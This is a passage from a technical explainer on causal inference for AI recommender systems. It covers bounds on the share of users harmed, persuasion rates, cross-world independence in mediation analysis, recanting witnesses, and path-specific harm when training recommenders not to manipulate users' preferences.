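A different characteristic could lower the upper bound and leave the lower one at zero. Suppose half the platform's users watched political videos before the experiment and half did not. Among the non-watchers, 10 percent favour politics with the baseline and 20 percent with the recommender. Among the watchers, the figures are 70 and 80 percent. The recommender can have turned at most 10 percent of the non-watchers away from politics, because only 10 percent would have favoured it with the baseline. It can have turned away at most 20 percent of the watchers, because only 20 percent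 do not favour politics with the recommender. The upper bound for the whole population is then 15 percent.

Kallus proves that the sharp bounds have this form for any set of measured characteristics X:

E[max(μ_0(X) − μ_1(X), 0)] ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ E[min(μ_0(X), 1 − μ_1(X))],

where μ_0(X) and μ_1(X) are the shares with the better outcome, under the baseline and the treatment, among people with characteristics X. The lower bound adds up the average losses in the groups that lose and ignores the groups that gain.

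Kallus also proves that the bounds meet only if, for almost everyone, the characteristics perfectly predict the outcome under at least one of the two treatments. For instance, if nobody in a group would favour politics with the baseline, the recommender cannot turn anyone in that group away from politics. In a simulation, the bounds narrowed from a range of 0 to 50 percent to a single point at 25 percent as Kallus made the characteristics more predictive, but few platforms could predict preferences well enough to reach that point.

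Even if each group gets the treatment that is better for it on average, some users may still get the one that is worse for them. A platform that wanted to maximize interest in politics would give new users the recommender and long-standing users the baseline. But up to 20 percent of the new users and 40 percent of the long-standing ones, or 30 percent of all users, could be less interested in politics than they would be under the other option. The lower bound on this share is always zero for such a policy, so the data can never rule out that everyone is getting the right option.

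### Estimating the bounds

Researchers have to estimate these group averages from limited data, and putting the estimates directly into the formula can exaggerate the harm. If a treatment that affects nobody is tested on a hundred small groups, some groups will appear to lose and others to gain by chance. Because the lower bound counts only the losses, they add up to apparent harm instead of being canceled out by the gains.

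Kallus avoids this by using a statistical model only to decide who belongs to a losing group, then estimating the average effect on those people from data that were not used to fit the model. The procedure divides the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, applies it to the one left out, and repeats this for each part.

Suppose the model correctly flags all the long-standing users but also flags a random quarter of the new ones. The long-standing users are half the population and lose 20 points on average, which contributes 10 points of loss. The wrongly flagged new users are an eighth of the population and gain 40 points on average, which offsets 5 points of that loss. The estimated lower bound is therefore 5 percent instead of 10, which is looser than necessary but still valid. Kallus proves that in randomized experiments, apart from sampling error, a poor model loosens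 the bounds but does not make them invalid.

Kallus applied the method to French programmes for unemployed people, where the outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, and the lower bound on the share harmed was zero without data on participants' characteristics. When Kallus included those data, the lower bound and its entire confidence interval were above zero. Some people must therefore do worse with public counselling. The method cannot identify them individually, although Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

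*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) offers similar protection for a much wider range of quantities, including the variance of individual effects. Its method also handles outcomes measured on a scale. Using people's characteristics narrowed the bounds in all three of the paper's applications.

### Preferences on a scale

Classifying people by whether they favour a topic hides smaller changes. Suppose the platform scores interest in politics from 0 to 100 and counts anyone above 50 as favouring it. Scores are spread evenly from 20 to 70 in the baseline group and from 25 to 75 in the recommender group. As before, 40 percent favour politics with the baseline and 50 percent with the recommender. The average score is 5 points higher in the recommender group.

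To find out how many people's scores the recommender could have lowered, pick any threshold y. Let F_1(y) be the share of people who score y or less with the recommender, and F_0(y) the share who do so with the baseline. Anyone who would score above y with the baseline but not with the recommender has certainly gone down, and by the Fréchet formula there are at least F_1(y) − F_0(y) such people. Anyone who would score above y with the recommender but not with the baseline has certainly gone up, and there are at least F_0(y) − F_1(y) of them. Taking the most informative threshold for each gives the Makarov bounds, here for a continuous scale:

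max over y of [F_1(y) − F_0(y)] ≤ share lowered ≤ 1 − max over y of [F_0(y) − F_1(y)].

In the example, F_1 is never above F_0, so the lower bound is zero. F_0 exceeds F_1 by at most 0.1, for instance at a score of 50, where F_0 is 0.6 and F_1 is 0.5. The upper bound is therefore 90 percent.

The share of people whose scores fall can come close to this limit even though the average rises. Suppose the recommender takes the 12 percent of people with the lowest baseline scores, from 20 to 26, and raises each score by 49 points, to between 69 and 75. Everyone else loses one point and ends up between 25 and 69. The recommender group's scores still run evenly from 25 to 75, and the average change is 0.12 × 49 − 0.88 × 1 = 5 points, but 88 percent of people have lower scores than before.

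If the loss is half a point, the share rises to 89 percent. Smaller losses bring it as close to 90 percent as we like without reaching it. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, show that this can happen with Makarov bounds, which may be impossible to tighten even though no population attains them exactly.

A loss of one point may not matter, so a platform may prefer to bound the share of people who lose at least 10 points. In the example, that share could be as high as 70 percent if the remaining 30 percent each gained 40 points. This population differs from the one in which 88 percent lose a point. Zhang and Richardson point out that, in general, no single population reaches the bounds for every size of change.

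Zhang and Richardson also correct a widely used version of the formula from a 2010 paper by Fan and Park, which can be too loose when a survey offers only a few possible answers. In their three-level example, 50 percent of people are at the top level without the treatment and 70 percent are at the bottom level with it. At least 20 percent must have dropped from top to bottom, but the older formula gives a lower bound of zero.

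Makarov bounds can be very wide in real experiments. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. Requiring monthly payments reduced borrowers' average financial cost by 19 percent compared with the usual flexible contract, but the Makarov bounds on the share of borrowers whose costs rose were 4 and 72 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 2 to 6 percent for the lower bound and 69 to 75 percent for the upper one. A larger experiment would shrink those intervals but leave a gap of about 68 points between the bounds. The researchers estimate that around 90 percent of borrowers benefited if each would have the same rank in the distribution of costs under either contract, but the experiment cannot confirm that they would.

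These bounds apply to the total effect of a treatment. Bounding the harm along one causal path requires additional structure, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains.

### How far people move

A platform may care about the size of changes regardless of their direction. A rise of 10 points and a fall of 10 points count equally in the mean absolute individual change, E|Y(1) − Y(0)|. An experiment does not identify this mean, but it does give a minimum value for it.

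Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport*, treat bounds of this kind as problems of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. We can picture the baseline scores as a heap of sand and the recommender scores as the shape the heap has to take. Every way of pairing baseline scores with recommender scores is then a plan for moving the sand. If moving a grain costs the distance it travels, the average cost of the cheapest plan is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions, W_1. The true pairing is one of the possible plans, so it cannot cost less than the cheapest:

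E|Y(1) − Y(0)| ≥ W_1.

For scores on a line, the plan that moves people least on average keeps them in the same order, and W_1 equals the area between the curves F_0 and F_1. In the example, W_1 is 5 points. The plan that moves people most reverses their order and moves them by about 25 points on average, so the mean absolute change lies between 5 and about 25 points. For yes-or-no answers, coded 1 and 0, W_1 is 0.1, which matches the earlier result that at least 10 percent of people changed their answer in one direction or the other.

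If the two distributions are identical, W_1 is zero, but the recommender could have changed anywhere from nobody to everybody. Suppose baseline scores are spread evenly from 20 to 70 and the recommender turns each score y into 90 − y. Someone at 20 moves to 70, and someone at 65 moves to 25. The distribution stays the same and the average effect is zero, although people move by 25 points on average. If the experiment finds a difference between the distributions, people must have moved by at least W_1 on average.

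Characteristics recorded before the experiment can reveal opposite changes that are hidden in the data for the whole population. In an example by Lin and colleagues, one group averages −1 without the treatment and +1 with it, and another group does the opposite. The population has the same distribution of scores with and without the treatment, so the lower bound on the mean squared change is zero. Analyzing the groups separately shows that each group's average shifts by 2, which raises the bound to 4. A platform that had recorded its users' tastes could similarly detect a recommender that shifts cooking enthusiasts to politics and political enthusiasts to cooking.

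This is harder with detailed characteristics, because each combination may belong to only one person in the data. Lin and colleagues therefore allow pairings between similar people, with a penalty that grows as they become less alike. Raising the penalty tightens the bounds towards those that exact matching would give.

### Comparisons that begin after the experiment starts

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on the day it happens. If researchers later compare only some members of each group, the result can be misleading.

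Suppose 30 out of every 100 users will take up politics within two months in either condition, and the other 70 will not. With the recommender, all 30 do so in the first month. With the baseline, 15 do so in the first month and 15 in the second. Among users who have not taken up politics by the end of the first month, none of the 70 with the recommender does so in the second, compared with 15 of the 85 with the baseline, or 18 percent. The groups differ because the recommender has already drawn in all the receptive users, and the 70 who remain would not have taken up politics with the baseline either. Comparing only the remaining users therefore makes the recommender seem to put people off politics in its second month.

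Vikström, Ridder and Weidner (2018), in *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions*, study the chance that people who have not yet made such a change will make it. They show that randomization identifies the average effect on this chance only in the first period. For later periods, researchers would need to know how the treated people who have not yet changed would have behaved without the treatment, so they derive bounds instead. The share of all users who have taken up politics by a given date avoids this problem because it includes everyone in both groups.

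### The persuasion rate

Economists who study news and advertising often report a persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 in work on Fox News and voting. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define it as the share of people persuaded among those who would otherwise not have agreed:

θ = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0).

The persuasion rate leaves out people who would have agreed anyway, because the message could not persuade them. Suppose a message persuades 10 percent of the population and dissuades nobody. The persuasion rate is about 11 percent if 10 percent of the population would have agreed anyway, and 50 percent if 80 percent would have.

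In the running example, 60 percent of users would not favour politics under the baseline. The recommender leads a share 0.1 + h of all users to favour politics when they otherwise would not, so its persuasion rate is (0.1 + h)/0.6. Since h can be anything from 0 to 0.4, the rate can range from 17 to 83 percent.

Jun and Lee obtain a single figure by assuming monotonicity, which means that Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every person. If the recommender turns nobody away, h is zero and

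θ = [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / [1 − P(Y(0) = 1)] = 0.1/0.6,

or 17 percent. The assumption fixes the entire joint distribution, which is the one on the left of the table of three populations.

This calculation also requires people to use the treatment they are assigned. Suppose 20 percent of the recommender group never used the recommender, nobody in the baseline group used it, and the researchers know only these rates of use. The persuasion rate could then be anywhere from 17 to 50 percent by Jun and Lee's formula, even with monotonicity, because the experiment does not show how the non-users would have responded.

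Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, add a backward persuasion rate, which is the share of people agreeing after exposure who would not have agreed without it. For the 50 percent of recommender users who favour politics, this rate is (0.1 + h)/0.5. It is 20 percent with monotonicity and between 20 and 100 percent without it. The rate comes closer to answering the question about Ana, who used the recommender and became interested in politics, but it still describes a group of people like her.

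Monotonicity fails if some people react against a message. A user with a mild interest in politics may tire of a feed full of it, and someone who suspects a chatbot of pushing a view may turn against that view. Jun and Lee (2024) call the assumption "no backlash" and show that, without it, the usual ratio is only a lower bound on the persuasion rate, provided the average effect is not negative. The true rate is higher if there is backlash, because the people who react against the recommender offset some of those it persuades in the average effect.

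Experimental data can sometimes refute monotonicity but can rarely establish it. Among long-standing users, support for politics fell from 60 to 40 percent, so the recommender must have turned some of them away from it. When the platform split its users by past viewing, support rose by 10 points in both groups. Those increases are consistent with monotonicity, but the recommender could still have turned 15 percent of all users away from politics.

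*Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), a paper on televised debates, describes monotonicity as the assumption that a treatment's effect is directional. The assumption is more plausible for a news channel that broadcasts the same partisan programmes to everyone than for a recommender that shows different videos to different people. A recommender may draw one user into politics and another from politics to cooking, so it can violate monotonicity even if nobody reacts against what it shows them.

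## Assumptions that link one person's outcomes in two different worlds

An experiment that gives some users a recommender and others a baseline can estimate average satisfaction under each. The path-specific objective scores an action using the preferences a user would have had under a default action. It therefore depends on how satisfied users would be with the recommender's feed if the feed had not influenced their tastes. No user ever has this outcome, because the feed has already influenced the tastes of everyone who gets it, and users on the baseline don't get it. Averaging over millions of people does not help, because the outcome is missing for all of them.

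Let M be a user's taste and Y the user's satisfaction. M(0) is the taste the user would have on the baseline, M(1) the taste with the feed, and Y(1, m) the satisfaction the user would have with the feed if their taste were set to m. The objective requires the average E[Y(1, M(0))]. This nested counterfactual combines the feed from one hypothetical treatment condition, or "world", with the taste from another. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) point out in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that no data, experimental or otherwise, carry information about the distribution of such an outcome without assumptions that no study design can guarantee.

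### Three populations with the same experimental results

Suppose a fair coin gives each user a default taste T, either politics or cooking. On the baseline, users keep this taste, so M(0) = T, and half of them are satisfied whatever their taste. The feed replaces each user's taste with the result of a fresh coin toss that is unrelated to T. Satisfaction with the feed could then follow one of three rules:

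- In a matching population, users are satisfied if their current taste is the same as their default taste.
- In a clashing population, users are satisfied if their current taste differs from their default taste.
- In an unrelated population, a separate coin toss decides who is satisfied.

The table compares what researchers would find if they could assign people to the feed or the baseline and set people's tastes directly.

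| Quantity | Matching | Clashing | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: share who prefer politics | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Baseline: share satisfied | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feed: share who prefer politics | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feed: share satisfied, at either taste | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feed, with everyone's taste set to politics: share satisfied | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feed, with everyone's taste set to cooking: share satisfied | 50% | 50% | 50% |
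| Feed, with default tastes: E[Y(1, M(0))] | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The populations differ only in the last row, which the path-specific objective depends on. Suppose a designer has another option that would satisfy 70 percent of users whatever their tastes. Under the path-specific objective, the feed is better than this option in the matching population and worse in the clashing and unrelated ones, but the designer cannot tell from any of these experiments which population the users come from.

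Asking users about their tastes before the experiment solves the problem in this example. Researchers can then look at the people in the feed group whose new taste is the same as their old one. All of them are satisfied in the matching population, none in the clashing one and half in the unrelated one. These people are a random half of the feed group, so their average satisfaction equals the value of the objective.

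This works because users would have kept their pre-experiment tastes on the baseline. But Ana's January score would not be enough to show what her March score would have been without the recommender, because the election and her sister's new job might have changed her interest in politics anyway.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that researchers could learn how one person's outcomes under two conditions are related from a crossover trial with no lasting effects. They would observe people under one condition, return everything to how it was, and observe the same people under the other condition. The effects of three months with a recommender are not easy to undo.

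### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

The usual way to get a single figure is to assume cross-world independence:

Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), for every taste m.

In words, knowing what someone's taste would have been on the baseline tells us nothing about how satisfied that person would be with the feed at any given taste. To see what the assumption contributes, split the objective by default taste:

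E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · P(M(0) = m).

The share of the baseline group with taste m gives P(M(0) = m). The other factor is average satisfaction with the feed at taste m among people who would have had taste m anyway. Researchers cannot identify these people in the feed group, but under cross-world independence their average equals the population average, E[Y(1, m)], so researchers can use that instead.

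One more assumption makes E[Y(1, m)] easy to estimate. If nothing influences both taste and satisfaction within the feed group, it equals the average satisfaction of feed users who have taste m. Writing A for the assigned treatment, the result is the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0).

For example, suppose 30 percent of the baseline group prefer politics and 70 percent prefer cooking, and the feed group has the reverse. With the feed, 80 percent of those who prefer politics and 40 percent of those who prefer cooking are satisfied, so the feed satisfies 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68 percent of its group. With default tastes, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52 percent. If 45 percent of the baseline group are satisfied, the feed raises satisfaction by 23 points, of which 7 would remain if tastes had not changed. Ordinary training would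 reward the recommender for all 23 points, while path-specific training would reward it for only those 7.

In the coin example, the formula gives 50 percent for all three populations, which is correct only for the unrelated one.

Researchers can weaken the assumption by requiring independence only among people who share measured characteristics C. They then apply the formula within each group and average the results:

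E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C = c] · P(M = m | A = 0, C = c) · P(C = c).

If C is the default taste T, this version gives the right answer in all three coin populations.

Measured characteristics matter even in a randomized experiment, because randomizing the feed does not randomize tastes. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave another 552 a booklet. To estimate how much of the effect on depression came from helping people find work, researchers had to adjust for earlier depression, because it strongly predicts later depression and probably also affects the chance of finding a job, which the trial did not randomize.

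### Two causal models that disagree about the assumption

Whether cross-world independence holds depends on what a causal diagram means, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the epidemiologist James Robins gave different answers. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own background noise:

M = f_M(A, ε_M) and Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y).

A person's noise terms stay the same whichever treatment the person gets, so M(0) is f_M(0, ε_M) and Y(1, m) is f_Y(1, m, ε_Y). Between people, M(0) varies only because of ε_M, and Y(1, m) varies only because of ε_Y. In Pearl's model, the noise terms are independent of each other, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are independent too.

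Robins's model assumes independence only between outcomes in the same world, such as M(1) and Y(1, m). Researchers could in principle check this assumption with an experiment that sets tastes. The model makes no assumption about how M(0) is related to Y(1, m). All three coin populations fit Robins's model, but only the unrelated one fits Pearl's, because in the others T affects both default taste and satisfaction with the feed. Pearl's model includes every restriction in Robins's and adds more (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025, *Bounds for causal mediation effects*).

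Farquhar and colleagues use Pearl's version. Their definition of a causal influence model requires all noise terms to be mutually independent. Designers who use their framework and leave a common cause of taste and satisfaction out of the diagram therefore assume cross-world independence, perhaps without noticing.

Lasting traits make the assumption doubtful for preferences. In the example of the feed that satisfies 68 percent of users, the 30 percent who would prefer politics on the baseline might be people who love an argument. The recommender is influential enough to give 70 percent of both this group and everyone else a taste for politics. With the feed, people who love an argument are always satisfied if their taste is for politics and never if it is for cooking. Among everyone else, five in seven would be satisfied with a taste for politics and four in seven with a taste for cooking.

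The experiment's results are the same as before. But if everyone had kept their default tastes, the feed would have satisfied all the argument lovers (30 percent of users) and four sevenths of the rest (another 40 percent of users). The true value of the objective is therefore 70 percent, while the formula gives 52. By the formula, changing people's tastes raised the recommender's satisfaction rate by 16 points, but it actually lowered it by 2.

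Andrews and Didelez call a trait like this a cross-world confounder and give a medical example. Suppose researchers want to know how much of knee surgery's effect on quality of life comes from faster walking. A gene might damage the joint, which slows walking in people who do not have surgery, and worsen scarring, which lowers quality of life in people who do. An artificial joint removes the gene's effect on walking speed, and without surgery there is no surgical scar. The gene therefore never affects both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes in the same world, so researchers who check within either world will miss it. Similarly, a recommender that largely determines its users' tastes can hide the traits that would otherwise have determined them.

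To see how much such a gene could matter, Andrews and Didelez calculated the formula's error under 327,680 combinations of values that they considered plausible. When quality of life was a yes-or-no outcome, the error was never more than about 4 percentage points, but this could be large compared with the effect itself. In one case, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. When quality of life was on a continuous scale, the error reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random noise. These figures apply to their model of knee surgery, and calculating the equivalent error for a recommender would require knowing which traits matter and how strongly.

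### Several time steps and the recanting witness

Even Pearl's model is not enough when a recommender makes many decisions in a row. Let S_1 stand for the part of the user's state that the system may influence, such as loyalty, just after the first action. If the action makes Ana more loyal, she will use the app and click more, and the path-specific objective counts those clicks. Her loyalty can also affect her later preferences, but the objective excludes that path by computing those preferences using the loyalty she would have had under the default action. The objective therefore depends on Ana's loyalty under both the action taken and the default, but only one of these values ever occurs.

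Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains:

- a path from the action to W that the objective counts,
- a path from W to the outcome that the objective counts, and
- a path from W to the outcome that the objective excludes.

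They proved that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is none and the noise terms are independent. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem with the condition reversed, writing that the effect is unidentifiable when there is no recanting witness. Their example, S_1, is still a recanting witness under the original definition.

Whether there is a recanting witness depends on the causal graph. For example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. In the model that Avin and colleagues use, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. If researchers want AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at its level without AZT, pneumonia is a recanting witness, because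 it has to take one value for its direct effect on survival and another for its effect on antibiotics. Holding painkiller use at its level without AZT creates no such conflict.

With a single time step, the recommender's objective excludes only the direct arrow from the action to preferences, so no variable has to take two values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exempt one-step effects from their claim that experiments cannot identify their objective.

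Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine path-specific effects when there is a recanting witness, by constructing two models that give the same experimental results but different path-specific effects. Their construction can describe a recommender with three types of user, each a third of the population. Users acquire a taste for politics if they are loyal, and they click if they are loyal, if they have the taste, or if a separate fair coin lands heads. The objective uses each user's loyalty under the new action and their taste under the default action.

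| User type | Model 1: loyal under default | Model 1: loyal under new action | Model 1: chance of a click | Model 2: loyal under default | Model 2: loyal under new action | Model 2: chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | 100% | yes | yes | 100% |
| B | yes | no | 100% | yes | no | 100% |
| C | yes | no | 100% | no | no | 50% |
| All users | 67% | 33% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 83% |

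In both models, two thirds of users are loyal under the default and one third under the new action, and loyalty affects tastes and clicks in the same way. Researchers see each user's loyalty under only one of the two actions, so no experiment on loyalty, tastes and clicks can distinguish the models. But the new action changes every user's loyalty in Model 1 and only type B users' loyalty in Model 2, so the objective is 100 percent in one and 83 percent in the other.

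Stronger assumptions can solve the problem. If an action raises everyone's loyalty by the same amount, researchers can subtract that amount to recover a user's loyalty under the default. Andrews and Didelez describe a weaker assumption for continuous variables, that people keep the same rank under both actions. Someone in the top tenth for loyalty under one action would then be in the top tenth under the other. These assumptions are hard to justify when the concern is that a recommender affects different people differently.

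Designers can run the same simulated user twice, with the same random numbers and different actions. Farquhar and colleagues say that the further assumptions needed can be made in simulated environments. But Models 1 and 2 are both simulators that would perfectly fit any amount of real experimental data, and a recommender would learn from different scores in each.

### Bounds without the cross-world assumption

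Researchers who do not want to assume cross-world independence can calculate the range of values that remain possible. For one time step, two tastes and a yes-or-no measure of satisfaction, write p_m for the share of people with default taste m and q_m for the share who would be satisfied with the feed at taste m. The share of people who have default taste m and would also be satisfied at that taste must lie within the Fréchet bounds from the previous section. Adding these up over the tastes gives

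Σ_m max(0, p_m + q_m − 1) ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ Σ_m min(p_m, q_m).

In the argument-lovers example, p is 0.3 for politics and 0.7 for cooking, and q is 0.8 and 0.4. The lower bound is 0.1 + 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.3 + 0.4, so the feed would satisfy between 20 and 70 percent of users at their default tastes. Since the baseline satisfies 45 percent, the part of the feed's effect that does not depend on changing tastes could range from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 25. In the coin example, the bounds are 0 and 100 percent.

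Breum and colleagues show that bounds of this type are always valid but not necessarily the tightest possible. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting them whenever possible, because wide bounds show how much a precise answer depends on the extra assumptions. In their knee-surgery case, the true effect was −0.055 and the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566. Bounds this wide are hard to use in training, because a system needs a score for each action and it will often be unclear from the bounds which of two actions is better.

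### Drawing tastes from the baseline distribution

Researchers can instead estimate a different quantity, called an interventional effect. It replaces M(0), the taste a particular person would have had, with G(0), a random draw from the tastes that similar people have on the baseline. The average outcome is then E[Y(1, G(0))]. Because the draw depends on the person only through the characteristics that define "similar", researchers can estimate this average without assuming cross-world independence. They can do so even when there is a recanting witness, provided they measure it and the other common causes of taste and satisfaction.

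The policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues recommend has this form, because it draws a user's later preferences from a simulation that starts from the user's current state. It therefore calculates an interventional quantity, although the path-specific objective is defined with the nested counterfactual. In the coin example, if the current state does not include T, the procedure scores the feed at 50 percent in all three populations. A system with another option that would satisfy 70 percent of users would then reject the feed even in the matching population, where the feed would satisfy every user's default taste. If the current state includes T, the draw always equals the user's own default taste, so the score is correct.

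Like all of Farquhar and colleagues' stand-ins, the draw removes the incentive to change users' real preferences, even with the wrong score. But the wrong score worsens the choice between actions, which depends on how much users with their own default tastes would like each one.

The objection to interventional effects is that they can indicate an indirect effect, meaning an effect through a variable such as taste, that nobody experiences. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero if the effect is zero for every individual. He calls this the sharp null criterion and shows that interventional effects can fail it.

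In a small example, the feed changes half the population's taste from cooking to politics, but these people are dissatisfied with the feed whichever topic they prefer. The other half would be satisfied with the feed if they preferred politics, but it doesn't change their taste for cooking. The feed's effect on tastes therefore makes no difference to anyone's satisfaction.

Suppose researchers did not record which half people belong to, and they draw tastes at random from the whole population. With the feed, half of all people prefer politics, so half the draws are politics. A person in the second half who receives a politics draw counts as satisfied, and this happens for a quarter of the population. If the draws come from the baseline distribution, all are cooking and nobody is satisfied. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, although the effect on every individual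 is zero.

In the same example, the feed satisfies nobody, but redrawing people's tastes at random from the distribution under the feed would satisfy 25 percent of them. Interventional direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the real total effect. Miles considers assumptions that would make interventional effects satisfy his criterion and finds that most of them would also identify the original effect based on nested counterfactuals, so the interventional version no longer has a clear advantage in those cases.

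### Splitting the feed into separate parts

Researchers could also try to give people the feed without its influence on their tastes. The separable effects approach assumes that the feed has one component that affects the outcome only through taste and another that affects it only in other ways. If researchers can assign the two components separately, they can run a trial with four groups, one for each combination. Breum and colleagues point out that such a trial could in principle test the assumptions behind separable effects, whereas no trial can test cross-world independence.

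Suppose only satisfaction on the last day of March matters. Researchers could give some users the baseline until March 30 and the recommender's feed on March 31. These users would see the feed while they still had their default tastes. In the coin example, all of them would be satisfied in the matching population, none in the clashing one and half in the unrelated one. Splitting the treatment allows an experiment missing from the earlier table, where users got either the whole feed or none of it.

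The trial's estimate is correct only if the earlier months affect satisfaction on the last day only by changing taste. If three months of good service also make users more loyal, and loyalty affects satisfaction, researchers have to decide whether to count loyalty in the taste component, in the other component or as a third component. Breum and colleagues show that each choice defines a different effect.

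The method is also hard to apply to a total reward that builds up over three months. Every political video Ana watches both earns a click now and influences what she will want later, so there may be no way to deliver one effect without the other. A company would also need new trial groups for each policy it wanted to score, and training compares many policies.

### A marker for the default taste

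In the coin example, measuring T solved the problem because T equaled M(0). Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, ask when a pre-treatment characteristic could serve the same purpose. They call it a susceptibility marker, S, and explain it with a vaccine trial in which M is infection and Y is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. S is 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection without vaccination.

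The marker has to meet two conditions. People with S = 0 never become infected, whether or not they get the vaccine, and people with S = 1 always become infected without it. Together, these conditions imply that S = M(0), and the nested counterfactual becomes

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] · P(S = 0).

Each term on the right refers to people with a known characteristic, under a single treatment and with M set to a single value, so the formula no longer combines outcomes from different worlds.

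The conditions also imply that the treatment can change M in only one direction. The vaccine may prevent infections but cannot cause them. The equivalent for a recommender would be a trait present in January that determines whether someone would be interested in politics in March on the baseline. The recommender could then remove an interest in politics but never create one, or the reverse if the researchers coded a lack of interest as 1. A recommender that draws some people into politics and others away from it fits neither version. T in the coin example also breaks the conditions, because the feed gives a taste for politics to half of those whose default is cooking. T still works because the formula above requires only that the marker equal M(0), which it does by construction.

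If researchers cannot observe the marker, they need more assumptions. One is that the marker does not help predict the outcome once we know a person's treatment, current value of M and other measured characteristics. This is false in the matching and clashing populations, because satisfaction depends on T even when we know the user's current taste. Researchers could test this assumption if they observed the marker. Under all their assumptions, Nabi and Benkeser again obtain the mediation formula. They present their conditions mainly to clarify what a cross-world quantity means, and do not claim that the conditions are plausible in most settings.

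### Harm along one path

Cross-world independence gives designers the average of Y(1, M(0)), but not the share of people whom the feed harms along a particular path. *Path-specific harm decomposition* defines three such shares:

- Direct harm is the share of people for whom Y(1, M(0)) is lower than Y(0, M(0)). The feed would make them worse off even if their tastes did not change.
- Indirect harm is the share for whom Y(1, M(1)) is lower than Y(1, M(0)). The change in their tastes makes them worse off, given that they have the feed.
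- Total harm is the fraction negatively affected from the previous section, the share for whom Y(1, M(1)) is lower than Y(0, M(0)).

The paper illustrates the difference with two groups of equal size, which the table describes as users of a recommender. A satisfied user scores 1 and a dissatisfied user scores 0.

| Users | Baseline, Y(0, M(0)) | Feed with default taste, Y(1, M(0)) | Feed with changed taste, Y(1, M(1)) |
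|---|---|---|---|
| Half who like the feed only after their tastes change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half who like the feed only with their default tastes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Total harm is zero because every user is as satisfied with the feed as they would have been with the baseline. But direct and indirect harm are each 50 percent. They do not add up to the total because, for each person, a benefit along one path cancels out the harm along the other.

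Suppose everyone in this example prefers cooking at baseline and politics with the feed. Cross-world independence then holds because M(0) is the same for everyone and so cannot vary with anything else. An experiment that could set tastes would reveal all three averages in the bottom row, but not which people account for each average. Direct, indirect and total harm could therefore each be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. For this reason, *Path-specific harm decomposition* calculates Makarov bounds for each kind of harm and uses people's measured characteristics to narrow them.

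The path-specific objective gives this feed a score of 0.5, the same as the baseline. But half the users would have disliked the feed with their original tastes, and they are satisfied at the end only because it changed those tastes. The average does not show this, because the other half would have liked the feed with their original tastes.

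## How much the effects of AI differ from person to person

If a recommender raised everyone's interest in politics by exactly 15 points, we could subtract 15 from Ana's score to find how interested she would have been without it. The more individual effects vary around the average, the less we can infer about her from that average. Statisticians call this variation effect heterogeneity. Researchers cannot measure it directly, but they can learn something about it by comparing effects between groups of people, or by comparing how widely outcomes vary with and without the treatment.

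### Comparing groups

The simplest way to measure these differences is to estimate the average effect separately for different groups, such as users who had and had not followed politics before. Researchers should define the groups by characteristics recorded before the treatment began. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, participants reported how many counterarguments they had already encountered and whether friends and family shared their belief. They did so before random assignment, so the conversation with the AI could not have influenced their answers.

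Comparing subgroups takes a lot of data. If researchers split an experiment into equal halves and estimate the effect in each, the difference between the two estimates has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes about sixteen times as many. Researchers who test many characteristics will also find some differences by chance, unless they set a stricter standard for each test.

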